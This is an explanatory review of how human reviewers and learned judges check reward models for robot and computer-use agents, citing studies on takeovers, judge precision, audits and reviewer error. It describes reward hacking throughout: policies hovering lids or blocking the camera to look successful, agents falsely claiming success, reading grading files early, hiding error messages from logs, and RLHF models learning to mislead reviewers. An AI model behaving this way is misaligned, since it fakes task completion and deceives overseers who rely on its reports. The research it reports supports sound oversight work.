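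To create more examples of failure, the team paired about a third of the episodes with an instruction from another episode or swapped in an unrelated utterance by the solver. The agent then trained in copies of recorded episodes, which replayed the setter's original behaviour whatever the agent did. This allows reinforcement learning without a person present, but the replayed setter can't answer questions. The agent also kept training to imitate people while it trained on the learned reward.

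### How well the agent did with people

In the main test, people gave the trained agent an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and then judged whether the interaction had succeeded. The agent succeeded 89% of the time. The Interactive Agents Team reports this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse.

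Human judges were essential to this result. The learned reward rose steadily during training and by about as much on held-out episodes, but a policy that exploited the reward model could produce the same two curves. The team also trained agents on hand-written success tests for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions people made up themselves, so even an exact reward can cover too few of the instructions people give.

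The DeepMind raters marked only recordings made before reinforcement learning began, and the reward model then stayed fixed. This worked better than the Pong evidence would suggest. The Pong labels came from the start of training, whereas the DeepMind raters judged an agent that could already do much of what people asked, along with recordings of people doing it properly. Continued imitation also limited how far the policy could drift from the behaviour in the recordings. Labels collected in advance can apparently be enough if they cover most of what the policy later does.

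The team warns that such a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so people have to add more marks as the policy changes. Raters also tend to judge only the last few seconds, and every mark counts equally, so an agent may avoid a step that looks like a setback even if the task requires it. For example, an agent that has to move a lid from one pot to another might get a negative mark for taking it off the first.

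### The second round

For one type of instruction, "Build a tower", the team repeated the process. In 55,000 episodes, people first asked the imitation agent to build towers, specifying the objects or the place. Raters marked the recordings, and the team trained a reward model and then a new agent. People then collected about 66,000 episodes with this new agent. The team added the marks from these episodes to the old ones, updated the reward model and trained another agent. Human judges rated each agent higher than the one before, and the last one scored higher than people did.

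Both times, the agent and the reward model started again from the imitation agent's weights. The design restarts the policy and keeps the labels from every round, the two choices that worked best for Wolf and colleagues with language models.

The second improvement could have come from fresh labels, more data, or both. The fresh labels showed mistakes that the first agent never got far enough to make, but the second reward model also trained on more than twice as many episodes. Separating the two effects would have required another 66,000 episodes from the original imitation agent. The team calls the experiment a proof of concept and leaves open how much data each round needs and how best to alternate between training and collection.

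### When a person takes the controls

Human takeovers are now common in robot learning, where a few minutes of steering can save hours of failed attempts. Four recent systems show what happens to the human input. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, the successor to the SERL software package. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLAC. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting a large pretrained robot model, and *PAKT* builds on HIL-SERL.

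| System | Source of the reward | Human input while the policy trains | What that input updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A success classifier for each task, trained beforehand | Takeovers with a 3D mouse | Policy |
| PAKT | A success classifier for each task, trained beforehand | Takeovers by pushing the arm by hand | Policy |
| VLAC | A vision-language model that scores progress | Demonstrations, and resets to difficult positions | Policy |
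| BEE | The operator's button in three tasks, a measure of image overlap in the fourth | Takeovers, and the button | Policy, through a model of the corrections |

None of the four uses takeovers to retrain a reward model. Suppose the lid robot's classifier gives a reward of 1 both for a hovering lid and for a lid placed on the pot. The robot can reach the hovering position in 40 steps, but placing the lid takes 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, from the first step, and proper placement is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. Even if an operator takes over in many episodes and places the lid properly, hovering still earns the higher discounted reward because the classifier has not been retrained.

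A policy that only copied the operator would not have this incentive, but it also could not improve on the operator's movements. HIL-SERL uses the corrections for reinforcement learning, and the discount makes the robot faster than a person.

### HIL-SERL

Luo and colleagues do the work on the reward before training begins. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images for training a classifier, which takes around five minutes. If the classifier makes mistakes, they may collect extra examples of its false positives and false negatives. The finished classifier is generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. Because it checks every image, even a low error rate leaves many chances for a false success. Adding its mistakes to the training data is therefore well worth a few minutes.

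During training, the operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. HIL-SERL stores the robot's own steps in one buffer and human demonstrations in another, adds corrections to both, and draws each training batch equally from the two. The demonstration buffer is much smaller, so training reuses each correction far more often than one of the robot's own steps.

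The trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Most policies took 1 to 2.5 hours to train. The researchers also removed the human input on three tasks.

| Task | No human examples | 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
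| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On the first two tasks, takeovers clearly helped in a way that many more demonstrations could not. Corrections show how to recover where this policy goes wrong, which demonstrations of a good route from the start do not. The reward also contributed, since policies trained to imitate the operator instead, with the same number of episodes and a comparable number of takeovers, succeeded 29% of the time on the memory card and 41% on the dashboard.

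A result of 100% suggests that the classifiers had no false positives that the policies could easily exploit. Each classifier only had to recognise one outcome at one workbench, which is much easier than judging any instruction in any kitchen. The corrections may also have helped indirectly. For the memory card, Luo and colleagues plotted where the robot arm went during training, and its movements gradually concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. A classifier trained on data from an operator is likely to be most accurate there. Corrections can therefore keep a policy away from false positives without removing them, and the policy might find them if it later explored more widely.

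The researchers also warn against long takeovers that repeatedly end in success, because these can make the value estimates too high, especially early on, and training then becomes unstable. In the lid task, the robot might fumble and the operator might finish the job. The estimate for the fumbled position would then rise, even though the policy could not have finished from there alone.

### VLAC

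VLAC comes closer to a general instruction reward. Its eight-billion-parameter reward model takes two images and an instruction, then estimates how much closer the second image is to the goal than the first and whether the task is done. A smaller version with two billion parameters controls the robot.

Zhai and colleagues used human help in different ways. In one version, the policy regularly practised imitating demonstrations from a buffer. In another, the operator watched for positions where the robot often failed and reset it there. In a third, the operator demonstrated how to get out of such positions and added the recordings to the buffer. These interventions changed what the small model learned or where it practised, but the researchers describe no update to the large model.

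The reward model had learned to judge completion from successful recordings, where images before the 80% point counted as unfinished and images after the 95% point counted as finished. As in Demo2Reward, most of the failures it saw were therefore early parts of successes. If the policy found a way to hover the lid so that the reward model judged the task finished, none of the human help would correct the score.

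The table gives success in ten trials per task.

| Task | No human help during training | Resets to difficult positions | Guided demonstrations | Demonstration replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping a desktop | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a bowl | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfolding a mat | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Scooping rice | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% |

Guided demonstrations succeeded in 39 of 40 trials and training without help in 35 of 40, which is weak evidence that the help produces a better final policy. The paper's figures contradict its claim that guided demonstrations and demonstration replay both reach 100% on all four tasks. The help sped up learning, by roughly 50% according to Zhai and colleagues. They call human intervention more of an art than a science, because the results depended on which failures the operator noticed and chose to address with a demonstration.

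### BEE and PAKT

BEE starts from a frozen vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into proposed movements. A small policy adjusts each proposal. When an operator takes over, BEE stores both the proposal and the correction. A separate model learns to predict how a person would correct a given proposal and how consistent such corrections are.

Consistency matters because people are precise about some movements and careless about others. In the phone-charging task, corrections varied about three times as much at one joint of the arm as at another. BEE therefore limits how far the policy may stray from the predicted correction by

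ρ = (1/*D*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where *a*ᵢ is the policy's action in dimension *i*, *â*ᵢ the predicted human one, σᵢ the predicted spread of corrections and *D* the number of dimensions. A deviation of 0.2 adds 4 to the sum where the spread is 0.1, but only 0.44 where it is 0.3.

With the same amount of robot time, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time across four tasks, compared with 38.8% for the original model and 57.5% for RLT, a method that also uses corrections but without a separate model of them. Copying the corrections directly reduced success on phone charging from 90% to 63.3%. Zhao and colleagues also tried HIL-SERL on two of the tasks, where it never succeeded and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. HIL-SERL trains its policy from scratch, and a few dozen episodes of a long task were far too few.

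In three of the tasks, the operator pressed a button when the robot had finished, so BEE had no learned reward that a policy could exploit. In the fourth, which was to align a cloth with a frame, a vision model outlined the cloth and the target area, and the reward depended on their overlap. The final test counted a trial as a success if the same overlap passed 0.85. If the policy had found a way to fool the vision model, the 90% success rate on that task would have included those false successes.

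PAKT's classifier learns from near misses that the user records before training. PAKT's new contribution is how people give corrections. The operator pushes the arm directly, and the controller limits the movement to speeds and accelerations that the policy could also produce. Compared with using a 3D mouse on the same controller, pushing the arm reduced the total number of interventions by 34% to 64%, while final success stayed about the same. One trained operator made all the corrections, so other people might see a different benefit, and only the memory-card task had repeated runs.

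The operator in *PAKT* also kept both hands out of the robot's camera views. Otherwise the policy might have learned to rely on a hand that would be absent when it worked alone.

### What takeovers do to the figures

Human intervention also raises the reward model's measured precision. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to put a lid on a pot. An operator steps in and completes 60 of them, and the reward model correctly accepts all 60. In the other 40, the robot works alone. It succeeds 5 times, leaves the lid hovering above the pot 15 times and fails obviously 20 times. The reward model accepts the successes and the hovering lids but rejects the obvious failures. Its precision is 81% across all accepted episodes (65 of 80), but 25% across those in which the robot worked alone (5 of 20).

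Precision estimates should therefore leave out episodes in which a person took over. These are easy to exclude because the Interactive Agents Team recorded at every step whether the agent or the co-pilot was in control.

Training curves have a similar weakness. In HIL-SERL, the curves show success rising while the time per attempt and the rate of takeovers fall. A robot that had learned to hover the lid could produce all three trends, because the classifier would end each episode early and leave the operator little to correct. An operator standing next to the robot would probably notice, but would need a way to label the episode as well as steer the robot.

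### Timing, or good demonstrations?

The results for takeovers are often cited in favour of live feedback, but a takeover differs from a prerecorded demonstration in several ways. It comes later, starts where the policy is failing, happens at a moment a person chose, and often ends in a reward the policy would not have earned alone. HIL-SERL's comparison with 200 demonstrations doesn't separate the effects of these differences or hold the total amount of human data equal.

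VLAC's results hint that giving feedback live is not what matters most. Before recording demonstrations for replay, the operator watched the policy for a while and picked the situations where it did badly. These demonstrations produced faster learning than guided ones, although final success was similar. Someone who has seen recent failures can perhaps record useful examples an hour later. Labels may also be useful when given later, since the DeepMind raters worked only from recordings and the second-round agent still improved.

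The missing experiment would vary takeovers and reward corrections separately. One group of policies would train with neither, one with takeovers only, one with fresh labels for the reward model only, and one with both. After training, each policy would run without human help, and reviewers who didn't know its group would judge a random sample of the episodes its reward model accepted. The researchers would also use each reward model to score the same set of hovering-lid recordings. If takeovers alone raised real success but the recordings still scored highly, the policy would have improved while the reward stayed wrong.

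A developer can get labels from takeovers with little extra work. When an operator takes over from a robot whose current state the reward model scores as a success, the system can save that moment for review as a possible false positive. The end of the correction may provide an example of actual success in the same scene. The Interactive Agents Team similarly used takeovers to find difficult situations for its tests. A person would still have to confirm each label, because operators also take over when a robot is slow or about to hit something.

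## How does review work for agents that use websites and computers?

A robot leaves its reviewers with little more than video, but an agent that uses websites or a computer also leaves a written record. At each step, a reviewer can normally see a screenshot, the reasoning the agent wrote and the action it took, such as a click or some typed text. The episode usually ends with a message to the user. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models of this kind, defines the record as

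*q*, *o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, (*r*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁), *o*ₙ,

where *q* is the instruction, each *o* a screenshot, each *r* the agent's reasoning and each *a* the action that followed.

The reward model is usually a language model or vision-language model, which researchers call a judge or verifier. It takes the instruction and part of the episode's record as input and outputs a verdict on whether the agent succeeded. Developers either use that verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning or train the agent to imitate only the accepted episodes.

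### A ticket with the wrong fare

Suppose the instruction is "book the cheapest refundable ticket from Leeds to Dublin on 14 May". At step 6, the agent ticks the airline's box for refundable fares. At step 8, it corrects the date, which reloads the page and clears the box. At step 9, it chooses the cheapest fare, which is marked "non-refundable" in small print. The episode ends at step 20 on a confirmation page with the right cities and date, and the agent tells the user that it has booked the cheapest refundable ticket.

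The final screen looks right because it doesn't mention refunds. A judge that reads only the last five screenshots sees passenger details, payment and the confirmation. The action log is also misleading, because it records the agent ticking the box but not the website clearing it. A person can settle the question from the screenshot at step 9 if they look for it. Reviewers are therefore safer listing the conditions in the instruction (route, date, refundable, cheapest) and finding the screenshot that shows whether each one was met than starting from the last page.

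### How often judges accept failures

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 episodes in which agents built on four language models did web tasks such as shopping and updating office records. They then tested 12 automatic judges against those labels. The best, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%.

Newer judges do better. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,019 episodes from websites, phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On a harder subset of 284 episodes, its accuracy was 69.7%, about the same as that of a judge that always answers "failure".

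In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that works through conditions much as the careful reviewer of the ticket would. It writes a list of criteria from the instruction before it sees the episode, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. For "the fare is refundable", it should pick the screenshot from step 9. One typical episode with 47 screenshots needed 65 calls to a language model. The researchers tested the verifier on 140 episodes labeled by their own experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators.

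Most of the figures in this table are arithmetic on the rates these studies report, so they are approximate.

| Episodes | Share that succeeded | Failures the best judge accepted | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues, 1,106 test episodes | 27% | 13% | 70% |
| Sun and colleagues, all 1,019 | 43% | 11% | 86% |
| Sun and colleagues, 284 hard ones | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Rosset and colleagues, 140 with in-house labels | 58% | 1% | 99% |
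| Rosset and colleagues, 106 with outside labels | 17% | 8% | 63% |

Precision is low in the last row because successes are rare, as in the lid example. If the best judge in AgentRewardBench scored a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the judge's precision would be about 25%.

Cost also pushes developers towards weaker judges. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained. On the hard episodes, the small judge accepted 42% of failures as successes.

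Hand-written test scripts tend to make the opposite error, rejecting successful attempts. In AgentRewardBench they had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of real successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a manual audit of every episode accepted by the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, found no false positives. Two annotators also looked for false negatives and found 37 and 35, with 34 in common. In one case, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not among the file names the script allowed.

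### How far people agree

The human labels are also uncertain. Lù and colleagues had a second person label only one agent's episodes on one of the five task sets, and the two people agreed 89.3% of the time. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, two outside annotators disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded in 22 of the 106 episodes. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. The verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

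Neither the verifier nor the annotators were necessarily right. When the annotators read the verifier's reasons, they changed 34 of their verdicts on success, 31 of them from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a convincing explanation, but one annotator described specific evidence they had overlooked. The agent had been asked to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results.

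In Sun and colleagues' study, three people labelled each episode, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Most of the 284 hard episodes came from those disagreements, so the three labellers must have disagreed on at least one episode in seven. The labelling and later checks took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes of human work per episode.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues count a task as done if a reasonable user would, so an agent may round $5.95 to $6. Sun and colleagues fail an answer that the agent never found or checked in the environment, even if it is correct. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 episodes that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled as successes and rejected eight. A developer should write such rules down before anyone labels an episode, or the reward model will learn a mixture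 of standards.

### The commonest false positives

Judges most often go wrong by accepting an unfinished task, which accounts for two-thirds of the errors that Sun and colleagues found. In one example from AgentRewardBench, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge accepted the episode and described the cereal as purchased. In another episode, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it had the item from the second row and second column, and the judge repeated the claim.

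Sun and colleagues think judges rely too much on the agent's own account. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the record, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing the judge different screenshots changed only 5 to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. The actions seem to matter more than the reasoning, since removing both lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8. Judges evidently need much of this text, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim at the end.

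False claims of success are easy to find in episodes already known to be failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a text-matching program to sort failed episodes by whether the agent had claimed success, and human reviewers confirmed 92 of the 100 sampled claims. The program can't identify false positives on its own, because agents that succeed also claim success.

### Audits around training

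People audit the episodes that developers train on, but often to check a filter before training. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators reviewed episodes from 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of 480 accepted episodes, 475 were full successes and five were partial successes. Of 480 rejected episodes, 25 were full successes. For *ANCHOR* (2026), annotators reviewed 100 random episodes and agreed with the automatic verifier on 87 (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%).

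Like the robot benchmarks, these audits don't test a judge against a policy trained to raise its score. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes WebRL, a system that trains its reward model on episodes from the current policy, much as VICE does. The survey still lists reliability under sustained training as an open problem.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of agent models, describes audits throughout reinforcement learning. The developers regularly checked recorded episodes for exploitation and used what they found to repair tasks and restrict the agent's access. An automatic grader also set the reward of confirmed cases to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout training, but that figure excludes any exploitation the checks missed. It is hard to say how much the audits helped without an unaudited run for comparison. It is also unclear how much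 of the auditing was done by people.

### Four cases in 4,352

The audit of Occamy-1.0, a model for office work that involves files, code and software tools, shows how unevenly exploitation can be spread. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the audit's three stages. First, automatic detectors look for signs such as a high reward for very little work. Each episode is then reviewed in the context of its task, and anything suspicious gets a second, independent review. Finally, the team compares high-risk verdicts with the raw record of the agent's actions and the evidence from the grader. It confirms a case only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

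In describing these stages, the team mentions human review only for cases with missing evidence, so the process was not mainly a human spot check. In its latest audit of 4,352 episodes, the team confirmed four cases, all from repeated attempts at the same task.

A random sample of 100 episodes would include at least one of the four cases only about 9% of the time. The benefit of spreading a sample over tasks depends on the sample's size. Suppose there were 1,088 tasks with four attempts each, and the four cases were all the attempts at one task. Reviewing every attempt at 25 random tasks would find that task about 2% of the time. Reviewing one attempt at each of 100 random tasks would find it about 9% of the time, no better than the random sample. Reviewing one attempt at every task would be certain to find it, whereas a random sample of the same size, 1,088 episodes, would miss it about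 32% of the time.

Reviewers should therefore label one attempt per task, across as many tasks as they can. When they find a problem, they should open the other attempts at that task. If they can't cover every task, automatic signs like those the Accio Team uses can help them choose where to look.

During training, agents could find answers in grading files that were available too early, or in public copies of the source data. If a task required a tool that didn't work, an agent might read the service's database directly and still earn a reward. Unlike the hovering lid and the non-refundable ticket, these exploits come from faults in graders and task data, so the audit doesn't show how often a policy fools a learned judge of instructions. They also need a different repair. The team now adds the grading files only after the agent has finished, which doesn't involve retraining a reward model.

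However, clustering is just as plausible with a learned judge. The ticket error might occur on every booking through one airline's website and nowhere else.

### What carries over from robots

Combining judges helps about as little here as it did with robot videos. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one percentage point. They also report that at least one judge in their pool was right in 99% of episodes. That figure is weak evidence that disagreement between judges would help reviewers find mistakes, because a pool with one judge that always accepts and another that always rejects would score 100% while disagreeing on every episode.

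Asking people to review only the episodes on which models disagree may not save much work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models labelled 150 episodes and disagreed on 74. People reviewed all 74, plus 30 of the episodes on which the models agreed. Reviewing agreements can reveal errors that both models made.

The written record makes some errors much easier to prove. A robot's video may not show whether a lid is touching the pot, and developers usually can't search their videos for a lid two centimetres too high. The ticket agent's log contains the exact fare it selected, so once a reviewer has found one non-refundable booking, a developer can search all the stored episodes for the same fare and correct their labels without anyone opening each recording.

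But the record may leave out effects that don't appear on the agent's screen. The airline might have charged the card twice, or added insurance that the confirmation page doesn't list. Judges are also unreliable at identifying unwanted effects when the record does contain evidence of them. In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge with the highest precision on success flagged 91.7% of the episodes with possible side effects, but only 7.7% of its warnings were correct. A person who checked every warning would review about 13 episodes for each correct one.

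The survey describes ProRe, which goes beyond the recording by having a second agent inspect the live environment after the task. For the ticket, this agent could open the user's bookings and read the fare conditions. In SmartSnap, also covered in the survey, the agent doing the task learns to collect screenshots as evidence for the judge. This gives the judge less to read but lets the agent influence what the judge sees, so a human reviewer should still have the full record.

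A reviewer may not be able to tell whether an email reached its recipient or a payment went through. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* allows the label "unclear" for such episodes. Leaving them out of training would be safer than guessing whether they succeeded.

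## What do human reviewers miss?

When a reward model accepts a lid that hovers above the pot, a reviewer can correct the error only if they can see the gap. The repairs described so far treat the human label as the truth, but a label is only evidence about what happened. Its value depends on what the reviewer could see and how often they make mistakes.

In the late batch of lid attempts, the reward model accepted 18 real successes and 499 failures. If a reviewer watched all 517 recordings and approved 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they would approve about 17 successes and 25 failures, a precision of 41%. The reviewer's precision is low because successes are rare among the recordings, which lowers a reward model's precision too.

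The 25 mistakes matter more if they have something in common. Suppose they all show a lid hovering at an angle that hides the gap from the camera. Once the developer retrains the reward model on these labels, it rejects lids with a visible gap but still accepts lids with a hidden one. Further training then favours hidden gaps, so the policy exploits the reviewer's errors instead of the reward model's. Eventually most of the accepted failures have a hidden gap, and the same reviewer, just as careful as before, approves nearly all of them.

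### When the camera hides the failure

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about Christiano and colleagues' early work on learning from human comparisons, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem. More labels from the original view would probably have made the problem worse, since the reward model had learned what people approved of.

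Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation mathematically. In their model, the policy has full information about the environment, but the reviewer sees only part of it. The reviewer forms a belief about what happened and judges the episode by its expected value under that belief. With enough comparisons, the learned reward for an episode *s* approaches, up to a constant,

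*G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′),

where *O*(*s*) is what the reviewer sees of the episode, *B* is the probability they give to each episode *s*′ that might have produced that view, and *G* is an episode's true value. Training raises *G*ₒᵦₛ, which can differ from *G*.

Suppose the lid robot can do one of three things, and a hovering lid and a resting lid look the same from the front:

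- It can hold the lid above the pot, which always works but is worth 0.
- It can try to put the lid on, which is worth 1 and works 90% of the time. Otherwise the lid falls on the table in plain view.
- It can try to put the lid on and then push the pot a little, so that the lid visibly moves with it. This proves that the lid is on but spills some soup, so a success is worth only 0.9.

A trusting reviewer believes that a pot that looks covered really is covered 95% of the time. A sceptical reviewer puts it at 50%.

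| Behaviour | True average value | Value to the trusting reviewer | Value to the sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the lid above the pot | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Putting the lid on | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Putting the lid on and pushing the pot | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The trusting reviewer's feedback trains the robot to hover. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better than the best policy would because the reviewer overestimates it more. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The sceptical reviewer's feedback trains the robot to spill soup to prove its success, which they call overjustification. Neither reviewer's feedback trains it to simply put the lid on, which is the best behaviour.

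Lang and colleagues prove that this is general when a given episode always looks the same to the reviewer. If a policy is optimal under the reviewer's feedback but not under the true reward, and the truly best policy is not optimal under the feedback, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In their example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the reviewer reads. If the reviewer isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, the agent learns to hide the messages.

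They also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what a simulated reviewer believed. In three of four test cases, the algorithm then found the best policy where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. Nobody has such a description of a real reviewer, and it wouldn't always be enough. In the lid example, every front-view label applies equally to a hovering lid and a resting one, so the algorithm can learn only an average of their values from the labels.

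### How often people misjudge robots

*Task Success Prediction for Open-Vocabulary Manipulation Based on Multi-Level Aligned Representations* (Goko, Kambara et al., 2024) measured how accurately people judge whether a robot has completed a task. Five people saw each instruction with two still images from the robot's own camera, taken before and after the attempt. They correctly judged 90% of 100 attempts from a large set of robot recordings, but only 79% of attempts by a Toyota household robot in a new test set. In some images the robot's arm hid part of the scene, and in others the relevant objects were out of frame.

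A reviewer with a full recording would probably do better than that. The two figures also combine false positives with false negatives. For the Toyota robot, people made the reference labels by judging whether the images matched the instruction, so some of the 21% may be disagreement over instructions such as "move the rubik's cube close to the banana".

Reviewers can still miss the decisive moment when they watch video. Chen warns that a model that samples only a few frames may miss a brief contact, a spill or a recovery. A person who skims a long recording may miss them too, and the DeepMind raters tended to judge by the last few seconds. Chen also warns that some clips end before the outcome is clear. If the lid slides off just after the recording stops, even a careful reviewer will approve the attempt.

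The last few seconds alone can also mislead. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. The robot turned the knob up, but the knob still ended within the range that counts as low. The final image looks right, and only a comparison with the start shows the failure.

### What the instruction leaves out

Reviewers also fill in conditions that an instruction doesn't mention. One instruction said only to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. When the robot left the mug there on its side, the simulator's test passed the result, but people rejected it because the mug's opening faced sideways. Most people would agree about the mug, but they may disagree about whether a robot that puts a plate in a cupboard should also close the door.

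Lyu and colleagues reduce this problem for an automatic judge by having it write down the conditions for success before it sees the outcome. It bases them on the instruction, the initial scene, a picture of the target object and a generated image of the goal. This way, an eight-billion-parameter model agreed with human labels on 96.8% of 6,500 attempts, compared with 82.5% when it judged from the instruction and the final images alone. They didn't test whether the method also helps people, but reviewers who write the conditions first are at least less likely to adjust them to fit what the robot did.

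Reviewers' judgments also depend on what they are asked. In *RoboArena* (2025), which describes the project that supplied Tian and colleagues with human scores, evaluators rated how far each of two policies got with a task and said which policy they preferred. The two answers didn't match in 11% of comparisons. In one case both policies almost solved the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that moved more decisively because the other had got that far by chance after several tries. That preference may be sensible, but a developer who used it as a label for success would be training the reward model on style.

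Reviewers disagree more often when the question is more detailed. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three people judged whether each machine-written label on a robot recording was fair. They disagreed on 26% of the labels that marked where one action ended and the next began, and on 39% of those that described what an arm was doing. The labels are descriptions rather than verdicts on success, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often reviewers would disagree about a lid.

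### Tired reviewers and displayed verdicts

Developers often plan for fatigue without measuring it. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded the quality of successful robot attempts in sessions spread over 15 days, with at most 160 attempts per session. They agreed well, but nobody graded in longer sessions for comparison, so the benefit of limiting session length is unknown. A developer could measure fatigue by showing reviewers similar clips with known outcomes at the start and end of a session.

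A displayed score may also sway reviewers. Someone who sees a 97% probability of success next to a hovering lid may look less closely for a gap or assume that the model had a better view. The best evidence in the studies covered here is that Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed 34 verdicts after reading the verifier's reasons, though they may have done so out of deference or because they had overlooked something.

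*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell independent judgment from deference. Its auditing software looks for wrong verdicts by the success checkers of simulated robot benchmarks. Two annotators reviewed every defect the software reported, with the checker's verdict visible, and both confirmed them all. They were willing to overrule the checker, but they may have deferred to the software if they knew it had flagged the verdict as wrong. Mixing in cases with correct verdicts, without telling the annotators which they were, would have tested this.

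### Do reviewers get worse as the policy trains?

If policies learn to exploit reviewers' mistakes, reviewers should approve more failures after training than before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human reviewers on two text tasks. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the question-answering task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that they approved.

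| Task | Reward used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A model of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering | A model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. Reviewers spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the others, or slightly longer. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of reviewers made more errors on the trained models' outputs, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

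The programming reward had the same weakness as the reviewers, because it relied on a few simple tests. In a pilot study, reviewers checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, and they were harder to read.

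As a control, the researchers trained models on the correct reward, which required the right answer or a program that passed every test. Reviewers judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. The models were correct more often, and the reviewers' false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the decline in reviewers' accuracy.

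Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering set-up. The training software cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), but the passages averaged about 5,000, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so a policy trained this way could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

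These critics reran the version with general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other two changes, accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original set-up, so the missing text doesn't fully explain that fall. They ran no human reviews and didn't retrain the programming model. About 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

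The paper had not mentioned the truncation or that the story was withheld from the reward model. The original team replied that truncation is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

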